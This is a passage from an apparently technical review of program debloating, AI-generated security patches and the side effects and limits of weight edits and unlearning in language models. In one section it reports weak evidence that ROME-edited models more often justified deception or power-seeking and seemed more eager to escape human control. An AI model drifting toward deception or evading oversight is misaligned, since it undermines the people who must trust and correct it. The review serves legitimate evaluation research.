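| BLADE | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | 29% | 57% |
| TRIMMER | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | 5% | 85% |
| OCCAM | 0% | 80% |

CHISEL, BLADE and Cov decide what to keep by running tests, and removed more than half of the code that the programs needed. TRIMMER, LMCAS and OCCAM analyse the program's structure, and removed almost nothing necessary but kept most of what they should have deleted. CovA, which adds structural analysis to Cov, falls between the two groups. The researchers counted lines for the first four tools in the table and whole functions for the last three, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. The averages leave out programs that a tool could not finish.

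The tools that rely on tests often removed code for situations that the tests didn't create. Cov removed the code that reports an error when the operating system refuses to create a directory. In sort, BLADE removed the locks that stop threads (parts of a program running at the same time) from changing the same list at once. Without the locks, sort may work on most runs but occasionally corrupt its data.

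BLADE deletes pieces of code and runs the tests to see whether anything breaks. While trimming rm, it deleted a check that skips the entries for the current and parent directories. The next test of rm deleted the test environment's /bin directory, which holds basic system commands, and BLADE crashed.

Removing only part of a feature can be worse than leaving it alone. CovA trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress files, but left part of the compression code in place. If a user asked the trimmed program to compress a file, it deleted the original without creating a compressed copy.

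Deciding which code is needed is partly a matter of judgement, and a user who never wants error messages might not mind losing them. The lost file and the missing locks are harder to excuse. Most of this evidence comes from tools that edit source code or a compiler's intermediate code. Bilal and colleagues included one binary tool, RAZOR, but inspected only parts of its output because they could not match the binaries line by line with the hand-trimmed versions. They found similar faults, such as a step in sort that RAZOR had made depend on an unrelated condition.

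### Repairs with the source available

Like debloating tools, security patches may fail even when source code is available. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes an experiment on this, which the company published in full as *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* Its researchers gave the AI models Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 six recently disclosed vulnerabilities to patch in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and a part of Chrome. They chose flaws whose complete repair required changes in several places.

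Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw. The researchers varied the working environment and the instructions, some of which deliberately contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. They discarded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently looked up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without wrongly changing behaviour | 26.0% |
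| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected complete, harmless fixes in more than 67% of cases. Some of the patches that changed unrelated behaviour rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. More than a third of the patches that repaired the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. One flaw, in the programming framework Spring AI, let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as code. The models often disabled certain characters in the text, but an attacker may find a way around such a filter. Replacing the component with a restricted version would be a sturdier repair.

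The exact figures are unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out problems that the paper itself acknowledges. The two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders treated the first official fix as the correct answer, but it contained a small counting error that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. A direct comparison with the corrected code showed the same error in 248 of the models' 783 patches for that flaw, while the graders had caught it in 24.

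If the graders counted all 224 missed patches as harmless fixes, removing them would lower the overall success rate from 26% to about 22%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that moved the flaw elsewhere in the code instead of removing it. These known mistakes make the models look better than they were, but 1Password notes that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better on the same flaws.

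Despite these problems, the experiment shows that incomplete fixes and side effects are common even when the editor can read all the source. Programmers also write incomplete fixes. *P2Patch* (2026) identifies official source fixes that left another route to a flaw open, in some cases until at least August 2026. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), some AI-written patches worked where the official ones were defective. One closed a second route to a flaw that the software's maintainers had missed for more than three years.

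1Password's 26% and SCRIBE's 13 out of 14 come from different tasks, though, so they don't show that binaries are easier to patch. The people using SCRIBE already had the correct fix and only needed to install it. 1Password's models had to work out the fix themselves, for flaws that the researchers had chosen because they were complicated. Even with only correct information about the flaw and its repair, the models succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the paper for correct guidance, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

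Opacity therefore seems to matter most when someone already knows the right change and has to install it. In Dai and colleagues' user study, participants who had the official fix failed in 52 of 54 attempts because the decompiled code had lost details such as which variables had to be adjacent in memory. After SCRIBE restored those details, the same participants succeeded every time.

Opacity probably also makes it harder to choose the right change. When fields have only labels like v37[2], a programmer may not notice the same mistake elsewhere in the program. But none of these experiments measures how much harder it is. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same editors flaws with no known fix, some to repair from source code and others from the binary.

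## Experiments on the side effects of weight edits

A rewriting tool can break a program even when asked to change nothing. A weight edit avoids that risk because it leaves the network's structure intact, so the network still loads and runs. A bad edit therefore seldom causes a crash, and people have to detect it from changes in the network's answers.

### What the usual measure covers

Researchers use the word locality for an edit's freedom from side effects. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, define it as a condition on every input x that the edit should leave alone:

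D(M(x), M₀(x)) ≤ ε

Here M₀(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to the possible answers. D measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest change the editor will accept.

Nobody can test an edited model on every input, so benchmarks use a short list. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each edit with one unrelated question and counts how often the edited model still gives the original model's answer. In one failure it describes, an edit was meant to teach a model that an athletics competition began in 2006. The edited model got the competition's date wrong but gave 2006 as the release date of a television season.

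CounterFact includes ten questions about similar subjects for each edit, but its usual score sets a lower standard than answering them correctly. The edited model passes if the correct answer is still more likely than the edit's new answer. Suppose an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, and a tester asks where another Seattle landmark is. If the edited model gives "Minsk" a probability of 50%, "Seattle" 5% and "Paris" 2%, it will usually answer "Minsk", but it still passes because "Seattle" is more likely than "Paris".

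A stricter score would catch that error, but only for questions on the list. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that predefined sets of related facts can't reveal which other facts an update has unexpectedly corrupted. Broad tests of ability can miss changes too. The run of 10,000 edits barely moved the MMLU score but changed the model's output on over 90% of unrelated prompts. Most of these tests also score only a short answer, so they can't detect a change in how the model writes a paragraph.

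### Prompts that share words with the edit

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether side effects depend on a prompt's wording as well as its meaning. They used AlphaEdit, which protects a sample of existing keys, to make 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. They then asked the edited model about unrelated facts in two ways.

Some prompts reused the edit's sentence with a different subject. If an edit changed the ending of "Justin Fleming was originally from", the prompt could be "Andrew Durante is originally from". Other prompts asked for the same fact in different words, such as "The birthplace of Andrew Durante is". A language model wrote these rewordings under strict rules, including one against repeating any two consecutive words of the edit apart from names.

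If only meaning mattered, the edits would disturb both kinds of prompt equally.

| Change after 2,000 edits | Prompts that share the edit's wording | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely next word is different | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability that moved between the leading candidates | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| A new answer from a related edit is among the 50 likeliest words | 8.5% | 4.3% |

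The gap of about seven points is consistent with overlapping keys, since similar wording probably produces similar keys. In separate tests on several models, Rizwan and colleagues found that a sentence's internal representation is often closer to that of a sentence with the same words but a different meaning than to that of a true paraphrase. The problem was worst around the middle layers but persisted in later ones.

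The size of the effect is less certain. A model's answer changes more easily when its confidence was low before the edit, so part of the gap could come from the rewording. CounterFact also reuses sentence patterns, so a prompt that shares wording with one edit probably shares it with many of the other 1,999. A single edit may have a much smaller effect.

It is more worrying that the model's top-ranked word changed for 49.3% of the reworded prompts, which shared neither their subject nor their wording with the edit. Some of those changes are harmless, such as "the" becoming "a", and some may have replaced a wrong answer. But the changes are far more common than a user might expect from AlphaEdit's proof of preservation.

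### Damage that builds up

*KLOD* (2026) cites several reports from 2024 that models forget earlier edits and get worse at reasoning and question answering as edits accumulate. But the outcome depends heavily on the editing method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME's scores for keeping earlier edits and for locality both fell to zero within 25 edits to GPT-2 XL, and ROME collapsed in the same way on GPT-J. MEMIT's scores on GPT-J were both 1.0 at every recorded checkpoint. An earlier draft of the paper attributed the collapse to weight editing in general, but the claim was later narrowed to ROME.

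*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why a small edit can do so much harm. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If an edit shifts the values along one direction by 0.1, the shift is only 1% of the normal range when that range is 10 units, but equals the whole range when it is 0.1 units. Each further edit can add to the distortion, and later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.

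The collapse is easiest to see in code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited three models that write Python, each with about seven billion parameters. The edits taught the models changes to Python functions, such as a new name for `tuple` or a different order for the arguments of `isinstance`. The researchers invented these changes so that the models could not have learned them in training.

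To measure side effects, the researchers used 924 programming problems involving functions they had not changed. Their measure, Pass@5, is the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passes every test. Before the edits, all three models scored 1.00.

| Method | Pass@5 after one edit | Pass@5 after successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| A-GRACE | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 and 0.95 |
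| FT-L (restricted fine-tuning) | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| MALMEN | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.37 to 0.91 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.28 to 0.81 | 0.00 |

ROME, MEMIT and PMET are locate-then-edit methods, and MALMEN trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. All four reduced every model's score on unrelated problems to zero, to two decimal places. GRACE, the only method that preserved performance on all three models, leaves the weights unchanged and stores its corrections in a separate table. A-GRACE works similarly but adds a small network to recognize when a correction applies, and it failed completely on two of the three models.

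GRACE's scores are nearly the same after one edit as after many, which suggests that some of its apparent loss is random variation between attempts. Such variation would lower the other methods' scores too, but it can't explain a fall to zero.

MEMIT failed here despite its perfect scores on GPT-J, possibly because these edits were larger. A factual edit usually changes a word or two, while Chhetri and colleagues trained each edit towards an entire corrected program. Good results on short facts therefore do not always carry over to other kinds of edit.

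The type of damage also changed as edits accumulated. After a single edit, most of the loss on unrelated problems came from programs that compiled but then crashed or gave wrong results. After successive edits, most methods mainly produced text that was not valid Python. One model edited with PMET wrote long strings of "defdefdef", repeating the keyword that begins a function. Python can read such a string as a variable name, so all of this model's answers counted as compiling, but none passed the tests.

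The number of edits a model can withstand may be hard to predict from smaller trials. Hakimi and colleagues' method edits single neurons to stop a model from reciting passages. They applied 100 such edits to OLMo-7B without resetting the model between edits, and repeated the experiment with the same edits in three different orders. The table gives the average results when the method could make up to five changes per passage.

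| Passages edited | Rise in perplexity (from 16.59) | Change in accuracy on three tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| 25 | 0.93 | −1.5 to −1.0 |
| 50 | 1.30 | −2.2 to −1.3 |
| 100 | 52.88 | −15.3 to −7.0 |

Someone who stopped testing at 50 edits would have seen only mild damage. The average rise in perplexity at 100 edits is misleading, because perplexity rose by only 1.51 in the best order and by 107.65 in the worst. Given that average, the third order must have added about 49. All three models had received the same 100 edits, so edits that are safe individually can be unsafe when applied together in some orders.

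A rival method, REVS, had smaller side effects. It raised perplexity by only 2.10 after 100 edits and lowered each test score by at most one point. But the researchers could still recover 26.0% of the passages from the REVS model, compared with 3.7% from the model edited with their own method.

When Hakimi and colleagues made each edit separately, they also found damage that broad tests missed. If their method suppresses "single" in the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*, it may also suppress the word in a sentence about a single ticket. They therefore collected other contexts in which the original model had correctly predicted the suppressed words. Their method damaged 19.31% of these predictions, compared with 4.06% for REVS, while accuracy on the three general tests changed by less than 0.4 points. When they allowed up to 20 changes per passage, the damage rose to 53.34%.

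### Side effects nobody had listed

Tests like these still require a researcher to guess where the damage will be. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to remove this guesswork by having language models read ordinary answers and propose the differences. Like DIFFER, the tool for checking trimmed programs, the method runs the original and edited versions on the same inputs. But two answers from the same language model usually differ in wording, so the method has to find differences that recur.

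The method first groups prompts by topic and collects free-form answers from both models. GPT-5 then reads 20 answers from each model on one topic and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model, acting as a judge, receives the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without being told which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the original model.

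The researchers repeat this 80 to 400 times for each hypothesis, depending on the experiment. They summarize the ratings as the chance that an answer from the original model scores higher than one from the edited model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A hypothesis passes only if the ratings separate the models better than chance. Because the researchers test many hypotheses, they also apply a statistical correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the hypotheses that pass.

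Pope and colleagues checked the method by planting known changes. They told one copy of a Gemini model to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and left the other copy alone. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using only prompts written for the other 35. At least one hypothesis identified the planted persona in every run, and on average 65% of the topics revealed it.

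The result varied widely between personas. Only 10% of topics revealed a planted opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended not to express it, while 88% revealed a wish to influence the world. The test was also fairly easy, because an instruction to play a role can affect almost every answer. The high success rate is therefore weaker evidence that the method would detect subtle changes to a few weights.

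The researchers then used ROME to make ten edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. The edits raised accuracy on the edited questions from 35.8% to 98.3%, and the usual locality score afterwards was 80.3%. The model also took a standard personality test, which measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word when the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement. The probabilities barely changed, shifting by about 1.5 percentage points on average across 135 traits.

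The free-form answers had changed much more:

| Prompts | Hypotheses that passed after ten ROME edits | Hypotheses that passed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and beliefs (Persona) | 41 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) | 37 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The edited model repeatedly brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Given prompts about film and television actors, the original model mostly listed their roles, with some mistakes, while the edited model often described them as political exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. One of the ten edits gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where a man was living when he died. Another gave Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and a third concerned a Soviet missile. None of the edits mentioned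 Belarus, so the model also brought up places related to those in the edits.

It also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales. Pope and colleagues suggest that the question format of the edits caused this. A locality score of 80.3% indicates that there may be a problem, but not what kind.

They also report an ethical drift, in which the edited model more often justified deception or the pursuit of power, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The judge scored 0.88 with the hypothesis about actors, but only 0.58 with one that described the edited model as more eager to escape human control, and 0.49 with that second hypothesis on other topics, which is no better than guessing. A hypothesis can also pass when only part of it is true, because the judge may rely on only one clause.

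The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the judge. For the ROME edits, the main judge accepted an average of 29 per set of prompts, while two others accepted 14 and 17. With all three, the edited model was easier to tell from its original than the unlearned model in the next experiment was. But the experiment used only ROME, which other studies have shown to be unusually fragile under repeated edits, so the drift may be milder with newer methods.

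To test unlearning, Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The personality prompts revealed no differences. On the Wikipedia openings, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. But with the other two judges, only one or two hypotheses passed in total, so this side effect is either very mild or absent.

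Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found much more severe damage by searching for it. They generated questions close to the unlearned subject and in other areas where the model might fail. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. Standard benchmarks had not revealed these gaps. Because 98.7% is the highest rate from a search designed to find failures, it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

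Pope and colleagues' method may miss gaps of this kind, because it compares typical answers and depends on the prompts it starts with. It is cheap, though, at about ten cents per hypothesis. Testing all 200 hypotheses for the ROME edits cost around $20 in language model fees.

### Methods that limit the damage

The methods with the best locality scores keep the original weights and decide, for each input, whether to use an edit. GRACE does this with its separate table. WISE puts its edits in a copy of one of the model's matrices and uses the copy only when the activations suggest that an edit applies. REPAIR, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds on this idea but also checks which edits are failing, discards the copies with the most errors and trains new ones. Like these methods, 0patch's repair of Equation Editor leaves the original unchanged.

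Wang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3 8B with up to 1,000 ZsRE edits:

| Method | Locality after 1 edit | After 30 | After 120 | After 1,000 | Reworded questions correct after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 68% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 99% | 95% | 82% | 62% | 63% |
| WISE | 100% | 86% | 87% | 51% | 44% |
| GRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| REPAIR | 100% | 87% | 100% | 89% | 65% |

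GRACE had perfect locality, but its edits rarely applied to reworded questions. A method that changed nothing would also score 100% on locality. REPAIR had the best balance in this test, keeping 89% of the unrelated answers and getting 65% of the reworded questions right. After 100 edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen from 65.9% to 63.3%.

REPAIR's advantage in locality did not hold after 1,000 edits on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 67% and WISE scored 72%, although REPAIR still did much better on reworded questions. The MEMIT figures may be unreliable, because Wang and colleagues report exactly the same scores for Llama and Qwen at 1, 30 and 120 edits, which looks like a copying error.

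These tests measured locality with short factual questions and one listed question per edit, so they could easily miss a drift towards Albania or a suppressed word in an unrelated sentence. A method that keeps the original weights should cause less of this damage, but only if it correctly recognizes when an edit applies. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* tests increasingly careful ways to make that decision. It reports statistically significant gains on current benchmarks, but then finds that those gains were misleading.

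## Experiments on whether a weight edit holds beyond the tested wording

A weight edit can also do too little. It may change the reply to the tested sentence but leave the old fact in place elsewhere, much as an incomplete security fix blocks one exploit but leaves another route open. High success rates don't rule this out, because researchers usually test an edit with the prompt they used to make it or a light rewording. In harder tests, they negate the sentence, ask a question whose answer depends on the edited fact, or let the model write freely.

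### Letting the model finish its answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers that language models had given to questions. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so earlier edits could not have damaged it. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but the methods averaged 38.5% when the researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat the questions in a realistic way.

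The usual test is lenient in four ways. It asks the bare question, without the instructions that normally surround one. It also corrects the model as it goes, which researchers call teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the tester replaces that with "Wilhelm" and asks for the next word. The test then cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, and it gives partial credit for matching words. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one after another on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions:

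| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| With instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| And the model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| And a language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| And the model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

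GRACE lost most of its score as soon as other text preceded the question, which fits its poor results on reworded questions. For ROME and MEMIT, the largest drop came when the model had to end its answer by itself. One edited model named Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first model had learned the right name, so part of the drop comes from models continuing after a correct answer.

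After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate in the realistic test was 9.3%, and one method based on fine-tuning accounted for most of that. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less.

An edited model can also give the new answer and then return to the old one a few words later. The usual test can't detect this because it checks too little of the output. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) therefore counts an edit as successful only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and never mentions the old one.

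### Asking what the answer is not

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested edited models on negated prompts. They applied nine methods, including MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each method made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Afterwards, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they usually completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" the same way.

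The researchers then made the edits the other way round, training the models to say "English" after "is not", and asked both versions again. The table shows how often Llama produced exactly the new answer, as a range across the nine methods.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 96–98% | 76–86% |
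| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 94–96% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 77–96% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 59–74% | 34–56% |

If the edits had changed what the model treats as true, the figures would be low wherever the edit and the question disagree. Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses entirely on every dataset, but their figures for Wiki-Counterfact contradict this, since only 4% to 8% of the answers after "is not" were wrong in this way. Qwen's rates were also low on Wiki-Counterfact, at 2% to 15%, compared with 52% to 75% on CounterFact. The paper describes these errors as usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but its tables show the opposite.

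### How unedited models handle "not"

The experiment lacks an important control, because Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models answered the negated questions. Those models might handle "not" badly for every fact, including the ones they learned in training. Some of the "English" answers could also predate the edit, because a model that learned Darrieux was a French speaker would be correct to complete "is not" with "English".

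Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, measured the first possibility. They took questions that eight unedited models had answered correctly, inserted "not" or a similar negation, and checked whether the answers changed. The models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model that Liu and colleagues edited, had the highest rate, at 71% on average and 86.5% on questions from RippleEdits, a dataset built for testing edits. Stronger models also repeated their answers, at rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

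An error rate of 67% to 77% on edited CounterFact facts is therefore close to an unedited Llama's error rate on facts from its training. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing methods make the new answer's probability very high, so edited facts should produce many errors under negation even if the model stores them like any others.

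Word order matters here as well. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". A locate-then-edit method changes what the model retrieves at the name, and later computation has to handle the "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that unedited Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have internal components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts and spoils the answer. Disabling those attention modules greatly improved accuracy.

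The negation test therefore doesn't show whether an edited fact is stored worse than an ordinary one, and the two papers' results can't be compared directly because they used different questions and prompts. A cleaner experiment would start with a model that handles negation well. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to do this, which raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other kinds. If a model trained this way still produced "is not English" after an edit, the edit would be the likely cause.

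The question in the last column of the table contains no "not", yet Llama answered "English" in 76% to 86% of CounterFact cases after an edit with "is not English". The edit was optimized to make "English" more likely after a sentence about Darrieux, and strengthening the link between her name and that word was enough to achieve this. Weak handling of negation may also have contributed. Either way, this kind of edit isn't a reliable way to teach a model that a statement is false. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related attempt to insert 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit, which improved the model's handling of negated text only slightly.

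### Judging the same fact true or false

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. A model that had learned the new fact should label it true.

| Dataset | Llama gives the new answer | Llama calls it true | Qwen gives the new answer | Qwen calls it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 46–77% | 65–94% | 27–37% |
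| ZsRE | 94–96% | 60–71% | 63–97% | 46–55% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 16–34% | 14–72% | 12–74% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 46–66% | 6–62% | 13–19% |

Most methods did much worse at judging the fact than at reciting it, but the scoring rule exaggerates the gap. The researchers left out cases where a model labeled the statement true both before and after the edit. By their description, they kept cases where the label changed from "true" to "false" and counted these as failures. Cases where the model already labeled the statement true before the edit could therefore lower the score but not raise it.

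The test also contains no false statements, so a model that called everything true would get full marks. This may explain why Qwen edited with EMMET called 74% of the MQuAKE statements true but could complete only 38% of them. After 2,000 edits, some models may also have become worse at true-or-false questions in general, which Liu and colleagues didn't check with unrelated statements. The drop on CounterFact is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

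### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues explain their results by comparing editing to an adversarial attack. In a well-known example, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels it a gibbon, though a person still sees a panda. The attacker searches for the smallest change to the input that forces the chosen output, and the resulting change has nothing to do with what gibbons look like.

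An editing method searches for a small change to the weights that forces a chosen output. According to Liu and colleagues, nothing in that search favours a change that relies on the meaning of the sentence, because the objective doesn't include cases where the new answer would be wrong. They think locate-then-edit methods inherently can't be both precise and faithful to a sentence's full meaning.

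The analogy makes shortcuts plausible but doesn't show that any particular edit uses one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the worry more exactly in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. An edit specifies the model's output for one piece of text. Many settings of the weights, perhaps infinitely many, produce that output but give different outputs for other text. All of them satisfy the objective, so the result depends on details of the method, such as which layers it changes and how it searches.

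Their experiment includes the control that the negation test lacks. For example, after an edit makes a model answer that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, a tester asks when Microsoft was founded. In unedited models, the edit's new answer was more likely than the correct one for 2–6% of such questions. MEMIT edits raised this to 70–75%. For questions about who founded some other company, the increase was much smaller, from 10–16% to 18–21%.

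MEMIT had therefore linked the new word mainly to the subject's name, largely regardless of the question. This is better evidence for a shortcut than the negation results are, because the questions contain no "not" and the unedited models rarely made the mistake.

Ye and colleagues disagree that the problem is inherent. When MEMIT searches for the value that will produce the new answer, it takes steps whose size comes from the original ROME code, and steps that large push the value far outside the model's normal range. When the researchers reduced the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, MEMIT did better on all their measures than MEMIT-LTI, a method designed to prevent this kind of overfitting. PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit use the same large steps, so the step size may account for some of what Liu and colleagues found when they tested those three.

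### Questions that depend on the edited fact

If a weight edit changes a model's answer for the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs, its answer for the founder's birthplace should change to San Francisco. The birthplace question is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two facts, and the edit supplied only one.

Edited models do poorly on standard tests of multi-hop questions, which require combining an edited fact with others. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) edited false facts into three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After ROME edits, the models recalled 86% to 100% of the new facts but answered only 18% to 24% of the multi-hop questions as the edits implied, compared with 16% to 22% before any edit. MEMIT edits raised the score by about one point. Even these scores are generous, because a model needed to answer only one of several phrasings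 of each question correctly.

ROME scored higher on real changes in the world, such as a new head of state, with 44% to 50% on the same three models. Mao and colleagues suggest that models are easier to edit when the update is plausible. But most of those questions took two steps, while most of the questions about false facts took three or more, so the smaller number of steps may also explain the higher scores.

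Ye and colleagues argue that such tests measure the wrong thing. Many of them have the model complete a long phrase immediately, which requires the edit itself to have changed every answer that follows from the new fact. Modern chat models learn to combine facts in conversation, so the researchers asked multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat format. They had a language model score how well each reply agreed with the edited fact, then converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

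| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

With ROME on Qwen, 57% of replies got full marks and 24% got none, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or didn't use it. In 81% of its correct replies, the edited model worked through the first fact and then the second, compared with 75% for the unedited model. Once a model has written that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, it only has to recall Jobs's birthplace, which the edit didn't change. Ye and colleagues conclude that an edit can generalize through the model's own ability to combine facts.

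The low scores of the unedited models show that the edits caused the improvement. It is less clear that the chat format affected the scores, because Mao and colleagues used different questions and gave no partial credit, and Ye and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on the same questions in both formats. Ye and colleagues also report that stronger models generalize better, but they tested only four, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, already scored 47 with MEMIT.

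Success on these questions also doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a crude link from "Microsoft" to "Steve Jobs" is enough for the first step. MEMIT-edited Qwen scored 60.8 on multi-hop questions but also preferred the edit's new answer on 75% of questions that asked something else about the same subject. A model can apparently use an edited fact in reasoning and also bring it up where it doesn't belong.

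### Rewording questions after unlearning

Unlearning has the opposite goal, that the model should fail to answer however someone phrases the question. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of them, made it forget 5%, and compared it with a model that had never seen that 5%. Their score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A score near 0 is strong evidence that the models differ, while a high score means the test found little evidence of a difference.

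When the researchers reworded the questions, NPO's score fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and SimNPO's from 0.04 to zero. LUNAR, which trains the model's internal activations to resemble those that produce refusals, fell from 0.54 to 0.34. The paper's own method, TULIP, which also acts on internal activations, fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Each score is an average of three runs, and some scores varied widely between runs. LUNAR's original score had a standard deviation of 0.41.

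Kim and colleagues suggest that methods such as NPO are weak because they act only on the wording of the original answer, so a model that starts its sentence differently can still produce the fact it was meant to forget. Asked for the name of an invented geology author, the original model replied, "The author's full name is Hina Ameen." After SimNPO, the model first repeated the details in the question, then gave the same name. A model never trained on the author made up a different name, as did the model treated with TULIP.

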